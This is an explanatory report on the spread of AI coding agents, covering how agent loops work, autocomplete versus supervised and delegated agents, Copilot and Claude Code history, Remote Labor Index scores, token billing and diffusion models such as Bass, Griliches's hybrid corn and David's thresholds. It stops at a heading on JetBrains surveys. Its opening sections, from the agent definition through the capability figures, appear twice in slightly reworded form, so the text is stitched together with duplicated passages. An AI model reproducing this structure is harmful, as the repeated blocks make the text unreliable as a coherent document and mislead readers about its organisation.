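# The spread of AI coding agents and the lag between capability and everyday use

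## What coding agents are and what it means for use to lag capability

An AI coding agent is a program that takes a software task described in ordinary language, then plans, writes, runs and corrects code over many steps with little or no human input between them. AI companies released the first widely used agents as research previews in early 2025, and by mid-2026 most professional developers surveyed used one every week. But the amount of work these developers hand over varies widely, and people outside programming use such tools far less. This lag between capability and use matters for forecasting the AI business because AI companies earn money from what people do with their models, not from what the models could do.

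*Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) defines a coding agent as a large language model (a system that reads and generates text) running in a loop with access to tools. A surrounding program, the harness, sends the model a description of the task. The model may reply with a request to use a tool, for example to search the project's files, edit one or run the tests. The harness carries out the request, sometimes after asking the user for permission, then adds the result to the record of the session and sends the whole record back to the model. If a test fails, the model receives the output as text and can use it to fix its own mistakes. The loop ends when the model's reply marks the task as complete.

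### Three generations of tool

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) sort AI coding tools into autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that take an assignment and work alone. To see the difference, suppose a shop's website rejects email addresses that contain a plus sign, and someone has to correct the rule and add a test so that the bug doesn't return.

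Autocomplete saves the developer some typing, but she still does nearly everything else. She finds the right file, works out which rule is at fault and starts typing, and the tool suggests the rest of the line. She begins a test, accepts most of the suggested code, runs the tests herself and saves the result as a commit, a reversible set of changes.

With an agent, she types one sentence describing the bug. The agent searches the code, proposes an edit, and runs the tests once she approves the edit. One test fails because the sign-up page has its own copy of the faulty rule, so the agent corrects that copy too. She watches throughout, can interrupt at any point, and decides what goes into the project.

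With an agent that works alone, she may never open the code editor. The bug is already listed among the project's tasks on GitHub, a site where developers store and review code, and she assigns it to the agent as she would to a colleague. GitHub's own agent runs on a cloud machine, where it finds the relevant code, edits it, runs the tests and proposes the changes in a draft pull request for her to review. She can follow its work in the logs. When she has read the proposal, she asks for changes or merges it into the project's code.

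This last method may well be the slowest for a one-line fix. In *Introducing Codex* (2025), OpenAI said tasks typically take 1 to 30 minutes and acknowledged that delegating takes longer than interactive editing. In *OpenAI Codex* (2025), the programmer Willison put the wait at about 8 to 10 minutes. She benefits when she has six bugs and assigns them all at once.

The two kinds of agent are no longer clearly distinct. Demirer and colleagues point out that Codex and Claude Code can each work either way, depending on how large a task the developer assigns and how closely she supervises it. A count of "agent users" therefore includes both people who approve every edit and people who come back an hour later to a finished proposal.

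### From Copilot to the agents of late 2026

GitHub opened a technical preview of Copilot on 29 June 2021. The tool suggested whole lines or functions as a person typed, and GitHub limited the number of places in the preview (GitHub, 2021). Visual Studio Magazine (2021) reported that a small group of testers had the tool at the time and that GitHub only planned a paid version. GitHub fully launched Copilot in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT came out. Developers then began asking chatbots about code and copying the answers into their editors by hand, until Copilot and Cursor, an AI code editor, built chat into the editor in September 2023.

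Agents reached developers in 2025. In February, Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* announced a limited research preview of Claude Code, which could search and edit files, run tests and commit code from the terminal, the window where developers type commands. Anthropic reported that in early testing, Claude Code completed some tasks in a single pass that would normally take 45 minutes or more by hand. OpenAI released a comparable terminal tool, Codex CLI, in April, and a cloud agent called Codex on 16 May. Older sources may use the name Codex for a different product. Visual Studio Magazine's *The Return of Codex AI — as an Agent* (2025) explains that the 2021 Codex was the model behind the original Copilot.

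GitHub followed on 19 May with a preview of its Copilot coding agent, which GitHub (2025) recommended for tasks of low to medium complexity in well-tested code. Only subscribers to the Pro+ and Enterprise plans could use it, and in an Enterprise company an administrator had to switch it on. The agent became available to all paying subscribers on 25 September, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent is now generally available* (2025). So for four months, some of the lag among Copilot users was due to lack of access.

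During 2026 the same companies took agents beyond programming. In January, Anthropic previewed Cowork, an agent for office work that hides the underlying code from its user, and in September it began merging Cowork with its ordinary chat application (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). On 9 November, 21 months after it had been advertising 45-minute tasks, the company released a new top model (Anthropic, 2026, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*). Anthropic found in its own testing that Fable 5.2 could work on loosely specified engineering problems for days and coordinate hundreds of subagents, each with a part of the job.

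### How fast capability has moved

Capability here means what a model or agent can do when someone uses it well, as tests or its best users show. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures capability beyond programming, using 240 projects, most of them from freelancers who had already done the work for pay. The projects cover 23 categories of work, including design, video, architecture and data analysis. Some involve code, such as games, but the index leaves out back-end development (the server side of software) because judges could not easily evaluate it on a web platform. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

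An agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges compare its work with the professional's. The score is the share of projects where the agent's work is at least as good and a reasonable client would accept it.

In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. By mid-2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 had the best score, 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The benchmark table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the November model at 41.3%.

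Better models explain only part of that rise. The Center for AI Safety, which created the index with Scale AI, also improved the set-up for the mid-2026 tests. It ran the models in Claude Code and Codex CLI, which developers use every day, and added control of a graphical desktop. A second agent criticised each piece of work until it passed or the budget ran out. Each project could take up to 24 hours and spend up to $50, or $150 for Fable 5. Few ordinary users work like that, and $150 is not far below what the median freelancer charged. Still, in the November table Fable 5.2 scores 41.3%, while its predecessor Fable 5.1, released only in September, scores 17.9%. I doubt that changes in set-up account for most of a jump that size.

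## What coding agents are and what it means for use to lag capability

An AI coding agent is a program that takes a software task in ordinary language, then plans, writes, runs and corrects code over many steps, with little or no human input between them. AI companies released the first widely used agents as research previews in early 2025, and by mid-2026 most professional developers surveyed used one every week. But the amount of work these developers hand over varies greatly, and people outside programming use such tools far less. The lag between capability and use matters to anyone forecasting the AI business, because AI companies earn money from what people actually do with their models.

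*Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) defines a coding agent as a large language model (a system that reads and generates text) running in a loop with access to tools. A surrounding program, the harness, sends the model a description of the task. The model's reply may include a request to use a tool, such as searching the project's files, editing one or running the tests. The harness carries out the request, sometimes after asking the user for permission, adds the result to the record so far and sends the whole record back to the model. The loop ends when the model's reply marks the task as complete. An agent can fix its own mistakes because the model receives the results of failed tests and can respond to them.

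### Three generations of tool

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) sort AI coding tools into autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that take an assignment and work alone. To see the difference, suppose a shop's website rejects email addresses that contain a plus sign, and someone has to correct the rule and add a test so the bug doesn't return.

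Autocomplete saves a developer some typing, but she still does nearly everything herself. She finds the right file, works out which rule is at fault and starts typing, and the tool suggests the rest of the line. She begins a test, accepts most of the suggested code, runs the tests and saves the result as a commit, a reversible set of changes.

With an agent, she types one sentence describing the bug. The agent searches the code, proposes an edit and, once she approves, runs the tests. One test fails because the sign-up page has its own copy of the faulty rule, so the agent corrects that copy too. She watches all this, can interrupt at any point, and decides what goes into the project.

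With an agent that works alone, she may never open the code editor. The bug is already listed as a task on GitHub, a site where developers store and review code, and she assigns that task to the agent. GitHub's own agent then starts up on a machine in the cloud, finds the relevant code, edits it, runs the tests and puts its commits into a draft pull request, a proposed set of changes awaiting review. She can follow the work in GitHub's logs. She reads the proposal, then asks for changes or merges it.

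Delegating a one-line fix to a coding agent may well be the slowest way to make it. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) says tasks typically take 1 to 30 minutes and acknowledges that delegating takes longer than interactive editing. In *OpenAI Codex* (2025), the programmer Willison put the wait at about 8 to 10 minutes. Delegation helps when a programmer has, say, six bugs and assigns them all at once.

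The two kinds of agent have become harder to tell apart. Demirer and colleagues point out that Codex and Claude Code can each work either way, depending on how large a task the developer assigns and how closely she watches. A count of "agent users" therefore mixes people who approve every edit with people who come back an hour later to a finished proposal.

### From Copilot to the agents of late 2026

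GitHub opened a technical preview of Copilot on 29 June 2021, with a limited number of places. GitHub (2021) described a tool that suggested whole lines or functions as a person typed. Visual Studio Magazine (2021) reported that a small group of testers had the tool and that a paid version was still only planned. Copilot launched fully in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT. Developers then began asking chatbots about code and copying the answers into their editors by hand, until Copilot and Cursor, an AI code editor, built chat into the editor in September 2023.

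Agents reached developers in 2025. In February, Anthropic announced a limited research preview of Claude Code in *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*. The tool could search and edit files, run tests and commit code from a developer's terminal, the window for typed commands. Anthropic reported that in early testing Claude Code had completed tasks in a single pass that would normally take 45 minutes or more by hand. OpenAI released a comparable terminal tool, Codex CLI, in April and a cloud agent called Codex on 16 May. The name causes confusion in older sources. Visual Studio Magazine's *The Return of Codex AI — as an Agent* (2025) distinguishes the agent from the 2021 Codex, the model behind the original Copilot.

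GitHub followed on 19 May with a preview of its Copilot coding agent, which GitHub (2025) recommended for tasks of low to medium complexity in well-tested code. Only Pro+ and Enterprise subscribers could use it, and Enterprise users needed an administrator to switch it on first. The agent reached all paying subscribers on 25 September, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent is now generally available* (2025). So for four months, some of the lag among Copilot users was due to restricted access.

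During 2026 agents moved further into work other than programming. In January Anthropic previewed Cowork, an agent for office work that hides the code from its user, and in September it began merging Cowork with its ordinary chat application (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). On 9 November the company announced a new top model (Anthropic, 2026, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*). Anthropic found in its own testing that Fable 5.2 could coordinate hundreds of subagents, each with a part of the job, and work on loosely specified engineering problems for days, whereas 21 months earlier the company had been advertising 45-minute tasks.

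### How fast capability has moved

Capability here means what a model or agent can do when someone uses it well, as tests or its best users show. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures capability well beyond programming, using 240 projects, most of them past work bought from freelancers. The projects cover 23 categories, including design, video, architecture and data analysis. Some, such as games, involve code, but the index leaves out back-end development (the server side of software) because judges could not easily evaluate it on a web platform. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

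An agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges compare its work with the professional's. The agent's score is the share of projects on which its work is at least as good and a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. By mid-2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 had the best score, 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The benchmark table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the November model at 41.3%.

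Better models explain only part of that rise. For the mid-2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety, which created the index with Scale AI, also improved the set-up. It ran the models in Claude Code and Codex CLI, which developers use every day, and added control of a graphical desktop. A second agent criticised each piece of work until it passed or the budget ran out. Each project could take up to 24 hours and spend up to $50, or $150 with Fable 5. Few ordinary users work like that, and $150 is not far below what the median freelancer charged. Still, Anthropic's table lists Fable 5.1, released in September, at 17.9%, and changes in set-up alone seem unlikely to explain a jump from there to 41.3% in two months.

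Even at the new score, more than half the projects remain undone. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI tried six models, including Fable 5.2, on real tasks from its own office, and none met its standard for an employee. Some uptake looks slow because people correctly decline to use a tool for work it can't yet do.

### Three gaps between capability and use

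Adoption is when a person or organisation starts to use a tool. Any adoption figure needs a threshold for who counts, such as those who have ever used the tool, use it weekly, use it daily or pay for it. Diffusion is the spread of adoption through a population. Intensity of use is how much each adopter uses the tool, measured in tasks, hours, tokens or money. The adoption lag is the time between a capability becoming available and a stated share of a population using it.

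When people say that use lags capability, they conflate three shortfalls. Some people don't use coding agents at all. Others use them for only a small part of what the agents could do for them. And some use them heavily without finishing much more than before, because the extra work piles up at a later stage.

Suppose that 100 developers each complete 40 tasks a month, and that they hand work to agents as follows.

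| Developers | Tasks each hands to an agent, out of 40 | Total handed over |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 4 (one a week) | 240 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 |
| 10 | 32 | 320 |
| All 100 | | 760 of 4,000 |

Surveys of the same office in the same month will find 90% adoption of coding agents if they count weekly use, but 10% if they count daily use. Agents handle only 19% of the office's tasks that month, and people do the rest the old way.

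If the ten holdouts each started handing over one task a week, the agents' share would rise from 19% to 20%. If instead the sixty light users handed over ten tasks a month, the share would reach 28%, and if they used agents as much as the ten heaviest users, it would reach 61%. At 90% adoption, nearly all the remaining growth has to come from existing users handing over more work. If the light users keep handing over the same four tasks while the agents become able to do thirty, adoption stays flat and the gap between capability and use grows.

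Suppose the time saved lets the group write 4,600 changes a month instead of 4,000, but colleagues can review only 4,200. The group then writes 15% more changes but ships only 5% more. Demirer and colleagues found a similar pattern among developers on GitHub, whose commits rose far more than their releases, the packaged versions of software that users receive.

Anthropic is an extreme case of heavy agent use. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive agents there worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. An AI company is not typical, but its employees have clearly adopted the tools and know how to use them, and they still run short of attention.

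### Tokens and billing

Models read and write text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of a word. Sellers usually charge more for output tokens, which the model writes, than for input tokens, which it reads. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside the Claude Code preview, cost $3 and $15.

Agents use tokens quickly because the harness sends the growing record back to the model at every step. In a hypothetical 20-step job, the record might start at 5,000 tokens and grow by 2,000 a step. It would end at 43,000 tokens, but the model would read 480,000 in total. If the model also wrote 500 tokens a step, the job would cost $4.24 at Fable 5.2's standard prices. Most of that input is repeated, however, and Anthropic charges much less to reread text it has recently stored. Storing text costs $10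 per million tokens and rereading it costs $0.20 (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). With storage, the same job would cost about 92 cents.

For this reason, the price per token is a poor predictor of the cost of a task. Franzen gives average costs on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a code change is good enough to merge into a real project. Fable 5.2 averaged $6.72 a task at its "High" effort setting. Opus 5.5, which costs half as much per token, averaged $12.82 at its "Max" setting and scored nearly the same. Fable at "Max" averaged $44.70 and scored worse than it did one setting lower.

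Instead of paying by the token, many customers pay by the seat, which means a fixed monthly fee for each user, usually with a limit on use. Willison noted that when Codex launched, ChatGPT subscriptions cost $20 or $200 a month, and only the $200 one included the agent at first. Other plans mix the two methods. GitHub's agent drew on an allowance of requests and computing minutes included in the subscription, with metered charges on top. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) specified that the company's estimate that Fable 5.1 would cost 25% less than Fable 5 applied only to usage paid for by the token.

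How closely spending tracks use depends on the method of billing. Two people with $20-a-month seats spend the same amount even if one uses a million tokens a month and the other uses 100 million. Their effective price per token, total spending divided by total tokens, is $20 per million for the light user and 20 cents per million for the heavy one. If the light user starts working like the heavy one, her token use rises a hundredfold, but her spending doesn't change until she hits her limit or buys a bigger plan. If she were billed by use, her spending would rise with her token use.

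## Theories of how a new technology spreads

Sociologists and economists studied why people are slow to adopt useful tools long before those tools included software, and much of their best evidence comes from farms. Their explanations fall into two families, which Geroski's *Models of Technology Diffusion* calls epidemic and probit models. In epidemic models, people adopt late because they haven't yet learned what the technology does or how to use it. In probit models, people may already know this, but they differ from one another, and the technology isn't yet worth adopting for all of them.

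If late users of coding agents merely lack information, the lag between capability and use should close by itself as they learn about the agents. If agents aren't yet worth using for these people, the lag closes only when agents get better, cheaper or easier to fit into their work.

### Rogers's categories and attributes

Most of the everyday vocabulary comes from Everett Rogers, a rural sociologist who drew together more than 500 studies in *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962). He sorted people by when they adopted a technology. The first 2.5% are innovators, the next 13.5% are early adopters, the next 34% are the early majority, the 34% after that are the late majority, and the last 16% are laggards. In his account, innovators have the money to absorb a failure and are in close contact with scientists and with each other. Early adopters have more education and status than those who adopt later,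 and their neighbours ask their opinion.

The percentages for the adopter categories come from dividing a bell curve of adoption dates at fixed points, so they are true by definition and can't be used to predict how fast a technology will spread. Nobody can tell whether today's users are early adopters or the early majority without knowing how many people will eventually adopt. The scheme leaves out people who never adopt.

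Rogers also listed five attributes that speed adoption, and these are more useful. They are relative advantage over the old method, compatibility with existing habits and tools, simplicity, trialability (whether people can try it cheaply) and observability (whether others can see the results). Coding agents do very well on trialability, since a month's subscription can cost $20. They do worse on observability, because a colleague can see that a change went into the project but not how long its author spent checking it.

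### Hybrid corn and the role of profit

Economists began studying how technologies spread by looking at hybrid corn seed. In *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) asked why farmers in some parts of the United States had switched to it much earlier and faster than others. He fitted an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the share of corn acreage under hybrid seed in each area. He then summarized each curve by its starting date, slope and ceiling, and looked for economic causes of each. He retold the study for a wider audience in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (1960).

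When farmers in a region began planting hybrid corn depended mostly on when companies sold seed suited to it. Hybrids covered a tenth of the corn acreage in some parts of Iowa by 1936, but in some parts of Alabama and Georgia only after 1948. A hybrid bred for Iowa did poorly in Alabama, so breeders had to develop new strains for each locality, and seed companies went first to the largest markets. Good southern hybrids hardly existed before the mid-1940s, so the late start there doesn't show that southern farmers were slow to adopt them. AI agents also reached different groups at different times, though the gap was smaller. Anthropic previewed Claude Code for programmers 11 months before it previewed Cowork for office workers, so a comparison of the two groups on any one date partly measures the programmers' earlier access.

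Profit explained much of the slope. Hybrids yielded roughly 15 to 20% more than ordinary seed almost everywhere, which meant 7.5 to 10 extra bushels an acre on land that produced 50, but only 3 or 4 on land that produced 20. Farmers with high yields and many acres of corn switched fastest. On Griliches's scale, a slope of 1.00 meant that an area went from 12% to 88% of its acreage in four years, and a slope of 0.5 meant that it took eight. He argued that profit should matter because people respond faster to a bigger reward, and because they notice a big difference sooner than a small one when results vary a lot from year to year. The second reason seems especially relevant to agents, because software tasks vary so much that a developer who saves 10% of her time may not notice.

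The ceiling on adoption also varied by region. By 1959 hybrids covered nearly all the corn acreage in most of the Corn Belt, but in the dry western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas adoption had levelled off at 30 to 60%, because hybrids lost money on the poorer land there. Griliches warned that a ceiling is "not unique or constant" and would change if hybrids improved or corn prices rose.

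Rural sociologists, who had interviewed Iowa farmers in the 1940s and found many motives, objected that profit was too crude an explanation. Griliches agreed that education, status and temperament help determine which farmers adopt first, but argued that these differences largely cancel out across whole regions. The economist Paul David recounts the dispute in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth* (2003) and adds that Griliches never explained why farmers in the same area didn't all switch at once. Hybrid corn needed weed control, more fertiliser and the tanks for it, more water and so perhaps a new well, and enough cash to buy fresh seed after a bad harvest. Because of these requirements, some farmers could be right to refuse hybrids even if they knew all about them.

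### Thresholds

David built his alternative around the horse-drawn reaper, which saved harvest labour but cost a lot to buy. For given prices there is a break-even acreage, and a farmer above it gains by buying a reaper while a farmer below it loses. In David's notation each potential user has a value *z*, here the acreage under grain, and adopts once *z* exceeds the threshold *z\**. If *F*(*z*) is the share of farmers with an acreage below *z*, the share who adopt is

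D = 1 − F(z\*).

Adoption grows as *z\** falls, even if the distribution of farm sizes stays the same. This happened when reapers became cheaper relative to labour and when McCormick improved his 1834 design in the 1840s. At each moment, every farmer is making the right choice for their own farm.

The same arithmetic applies to a coding agent. Suppose it saves a developer $5 of time on each suitable task, while the subscription and the time spent checking its work and keeping up with changes cost her $100 a month. She breaks even at 20 suitable tasks a month. If a better model raises the saving to $10 a task, she breaks even at 10. Developers with the same costs and between 10 and 20 suitable tasks a month now have a reason to start, even if no colleague persuades them.

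Evidence on reapers partly supports the theory. Pomfret (1976), in *The Mechanization of Reaping in Nineteenth-Century Ontario*, applied David's model to the years 1850 to 1870, using data on farm sizes. The model reproduced the S-shaped path of adoption, and he attributed more of it to better reaper design than to growing farms or changing prices. But Olmstead and Rhode (1995), in *Beyond the Threshold*, found a surprising number of small farmers among the early buyers, who could afford a reaper because they shared it or hired it out to neighbours. Subscriptions to coding agents lower the money threshold further, because users don't have to buy the hardware that runs them. I expect that threshold to be low for most professional developers, and the remaining thresholds to be the time and organisation needed to learn what to delegate, write tests the agent can run, and get permission from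 an employer.

### The Bass model

The best-known epidemic model comes from marketing. Frank Bass set it out in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969). He assumed that the timing of a person's first purchase depends on how many people have already bought. He tested the model on historical sales of eleven consumer durables, and it predicted the size and date of the sales peak well.

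The equation is

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F).

*F* is the share of eventual adopters who have adopted by time *t*, and 1 − *F* is the share still to come. The term in the first bracket is the rate at which those remaining people adopt. It has a constant part, *p*, for influences from outside the group such as advertising and news, and a part *qF* that grows with the number of existing users, for word of mouth and imitation. Starting from no users, the solution is

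F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p) e^(−(p+q)t)).

If *p* = 0.03 and *q* = 0.9 a year, eventual users adopt at a rate of 3% a year at launch. Once half of them have adopted, the rate among the rest is 0.03 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 48% a year, which is sixteen times as high.

| Years since launch | Share who have adopted | Multiple of the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | |
| 2 | 15% | 3.2 |
| 3 | 33% | 2.2 |
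| 4 | 57% | 1.7 |
| 5 | 77% | 1.4 |

The product in this example never improves and its price never falls, yet the number of users more than triples in the second year and more than doubles in the third. A company's user numbers can therefore triple in a year without its product getting better, and its growth can slow from 3.2 times to 1.7 times without progress having stalled. Over the whole process, only about 11% of users adopt through *p*, and the rest adopt through imitation.

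A *q* of 0.9 is high compared with past products, for which *q* has averaged about 0.38 and *p* about 0.03 a year. With those averages, adoption would reach only 33% after five years instead of 77%. *The Bass Model* (Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, 2007) points out that nearly all the past data come from innovations that succeeded, so forecasts based on them are biased towards predicting success.

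It is tempting to read *q* as a measurement of word of mouth. David shows why that would be a mistake. If users' *z* values follow a particular bell-like distribution (the log-logistic) and the threshold falls by a constant percentage a year, then the threshold model gives

ln[D/(1 − D)] = constant + γλt,

where λ is the rate at which the threshold falls and γ is larger the more alike the users are. This is exactly a logistic curve. A threshold that halves every year (λ = 0.69), with γ = 1.3, produces a slope of 0.9, the same slope as pure imitation with *q* = 0.9. Yet nobody in the threshold model learns anything from anybody. David calls most of these rival explanations "observationally equivalent" at the level of the total curve.

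*Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations* (Young, 2006) identifies features of adoption curves that hold however much people differ from one another. If people adopt late purely through inertia, adoption is fastest at the start and the curve is not S-shaped. Under contagion, the user base's percentage growth rate must fall from the start, whereas under some threshold and learning processes it can rise for a while. A rising percentage growth rate is therefore evidence against contagion alone, at least for a product that stays the same. Young adds that a model driven by outside changes, such as falling prices, can fit any rising curve, so it predicts nothing until someone measures those changes separately.

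### What early adopters do for later ones

In the Bass model, an early adopter only passes on the news that a product exists. That news can't help others much when the product is as famous as ChatGPT, and early users probably help more by showing what happened when they tried it.

Young models this as social learning. People start with different beliefs about whether the innovation is any good. The optimists adopt it first, others watch their results, and each sceptic adopts it once the evidence outweighs her doubts. For example, a developer might expect an agent to waste an hour of her time each week, and hold that belief as firmly as if she had watched 20 colleagues lose an hour each. If the tool saves its users two hours a week on average, she needs to see 11 users' results before she changes her mind. If it saves four hours, six users' results are enough.

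This matches Griliches's finding that technologies with larger gains spread faster. When a product changes quickly, old evidence about a bad version also slows the spread of a good one. Suppose she has already seen five colleagues lose an hour each with last year's version, and she doesn't discount that experience. She now needs 13 good results instead of 11.

Early users also build things that others need. For hybrid corn these were fertiliser tanks and wells, and each farm had to have its own. But in software, a developer who writes good tests, or instructions that tell an agent how a project works, makes the agent more useful to everyone on that project. Early customers also pay for improvements to the technology. Stokey (2021) describes how adoption by some users makes it easier for a broader set to follow, as the technology improves and becomes cheaper to adopt.

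Firms may also wait because they expect a technology to improve, even if they already understand it well. In a model by David and his colleague Trond Olsen, a firm should buy a machine when the yearly benefit covers the interest on its price plus the amount by which the price will fall in the coming year. If connecting an agent to a company's old systems costs $10,000 today and will cost $6,000 next year, then at 5% interest the company should wait unless the agent brings in more than about $4,500 over the year.

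Early adopters have more to gain than later ones in threshold models, higher hopes in social learning models, and more money and better contacts in Rogers's account. On any of these accounts, multiplying the first users' gains or hours of use by the number of people yet to adopt risks overstating the total. In Iowa, however, farmers who tried hybrid corn early planted it on only a small part of their land at first, while those who adopted very late started with a larger share, presumably because their neighbours had already tested it.

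### How long diffusion has taken

The longest measured lags are between countries. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after invention. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) gives an average of 42 years for 25 technologies in 139 countries. Neither average is much use as a forecast for agents, because both measure how long a technology takes to arrive in a country, both include steam-age inventions, and Comin and Hobijn found that newer technologies arrived faster.

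Electric motors are a closer parallel, because they were on sale and the delay came from how people used them. Edison opened generating stations in New York and London in 1881, and within about two years electric motors were driving factory machinery. Yet in 1900 motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical drive power in American factories, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*.

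Paul David explained the delay in a 1990 paper, "The Dynamo and the Computer", which History News Network summarises. A steam factory ran all its machines from one huge engine through belts and shafts, so its owner stacked the floors around the engine, and the drive belts all ran at one speed. Replacing the engine with one big electric motor changed little. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor and owners could lay out the factory around the work. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, traces this change from 1880 to 1930. David and Wright (1999), in *Historical Reflections on the Future of the ICT Revolution*, found that American manufacturing output grew by less than 1% a year relative to the labour and capital used for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year after 1919.

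If agents follow this pattern, a software team that adds one to its old routine is like a factory that bolted an electric motor onto the steam engine's shaft. But a factory owner had to write off a building, while a software team mostly has to change how it reviews and tests code, which is cheaper but can still take a while.

Consumer products have spread faster. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* fitted trends to the share of American households with technologies such as electricity, telephones and microwaves. The time a technology took to reach 70% of households fell from about 40 years in 1900 to about 17 in 2000. The sample excludes technologies that never reached 70%, so it may overstate how quickly a typical invention spread. If ChatGPT had followed the trend extended to 2022, it would have taken about 8 years to reach 10% and 10.5 years to reach 30%. Epoch AI estimates that 10%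 of Americans used it weekly after just under two years, and 30% about six months later.

That estimate is rough because it relies on the American share of visits to the website, but the gap is too large for moderate errors to close. Opening a free web page is also a much smaller commitment than wiring a house. The same article has evidence that people who already pay for models move even faster. On OpenRouter, a service through which customers reach many companies' models, nearly all paid use of Anthropic's models shifted to the newest one within two months. But those customers can switch models by changing a setting, which is less than someone has to change to start using an agent for the first time.

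### How well the theories fit coding agents

Coding agents differ from reapers and televisions in at least three ways. People can start using them at once over the internet, the agents change as they spread, and one adopter may use them a thousand times as much as another.

Instant access to coding agents removes the delays of shipping, local crop breeding and stock shortages, but it doesn't reduce the work of learning to use the agents, checking their output and reorganising around them. It also makes them easy to stop using. Bass's model counts first purchases of goods such as refrigerators, which buyers keep. It would also count a developer who tries an agent once and never opens it again as an adopter.

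Product improvement is a bigger difficulty, because the basic Bass model has a fixed number of eventual users. *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* finds that farm tractors spread quickly in the few jobs that early models could do, but spread more widely only after engineers made them more general. Someone who had fitted a curve to the early jobs would have concluded that the market was nearly full.

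The same mistake, treating the ceiling on adoption as fixed, is easy to make with agents. If an office has 1,000 staff, 100 of them programmers, and an agent is useful only for programming, the ceiling is 100 users. When 80 programmers use it, adoption is at 80% of the ceiling and growth looks nearly over. If a new version then handles spreadsheets and reports well enough for 500 of the staff, the same 80 users are at 16% of the new ceiling, and a second S-curve begins on top of the first.

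Counting only whether people use a tool also misses how much they use it, as with the 100 developers earlier, and the distortion is extreme when some people use a thousand times as much as others. If 90 of 100 users each use one million tokens a month and the other ten each use 1,000 million, the total is 10,090 million. Adding 100 light users would double adoption but raise token use by only about 1%, while one light user becoming a heavy one would raise token use by about 10% without changing adoption. Actual usage logs, which a later section covers, are needed to determine how close real users come to this example.

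Griliches partly avoided the problem by counting acres instead of farmers, so if a farmer planted hybrids on a tenth of his corn land, only that tenth counted. But his measure could never pass 100% of the land. Agent use has no such limit, because agents can write tests, try out alternatives and do other work that nobody would have paid a person to do. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006) looked at about 115 technologies in over 150 countries and found that the logistic curve no longer fits once the data include how much each adopter uses. *The Intensive Margin of Technology Adoption* gives the example of landline calls relative to the size of the economy, where the curves for different countries look like one curve shifted sideways and also up or down. The sideways shift reflects how late a country is and the vertical shift reflects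 how much it uses, so one number can't capture both.

Even for a simple count of users, the ceiling is hard to estimate from the first years of data. The table compares the earlier Bass example, in which everyone eventually adopts, with a second Bass curve in which only half the population ever adopts (*p* = 0.056 and *q* = 1.07 among that half).

| Years since launch | Users if the ceiling is 100% | Users if the ceiling is 50% |
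|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 1.5 | 8.9% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 14.9% | 14.9% |
| 3 | 33.0% | 29.2% |
| 4 | 56.5% | 40.8% |
| 5 | 77.0% | 46.6% |

For two years the curves differ by no more than a tenth of a percentage point, which is too little to detect in a survey of 1,000 people, where the margin of error at that level is about two points. By year five one market is still growing and the other is almost full. This is a reason to be cautious about forecasts such as Epoch AI's, which extrapolates from corporate card data that about 80% of American businesses will pay for AI by 2028. Epoch AI itself calls the extrapolation naive.

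Lilien and colleagues recommend estimating the ceiling from another source, such as a survey of what people intend to buy in the long run, and using sales data only for *p* and *q*. That is sensible for a room thermostat, but people surveyed about agents would have to guess what they would do with versions that don't exist yet.

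## Surveys of professional developers

Most of the evidence on how many developers use coding agents comes from surveys, which disagree. JetBrains, which sells programming tools and an agent called Junie, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers worldwide from May to July 2026. Its *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% used them daily. In late April, Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, had found only 50% using agents weekly. Weekly use can't have risen by 40 percentage points in two months, so most of the gap must come from who answered and how they understood the question.

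### The JetBrains surveys

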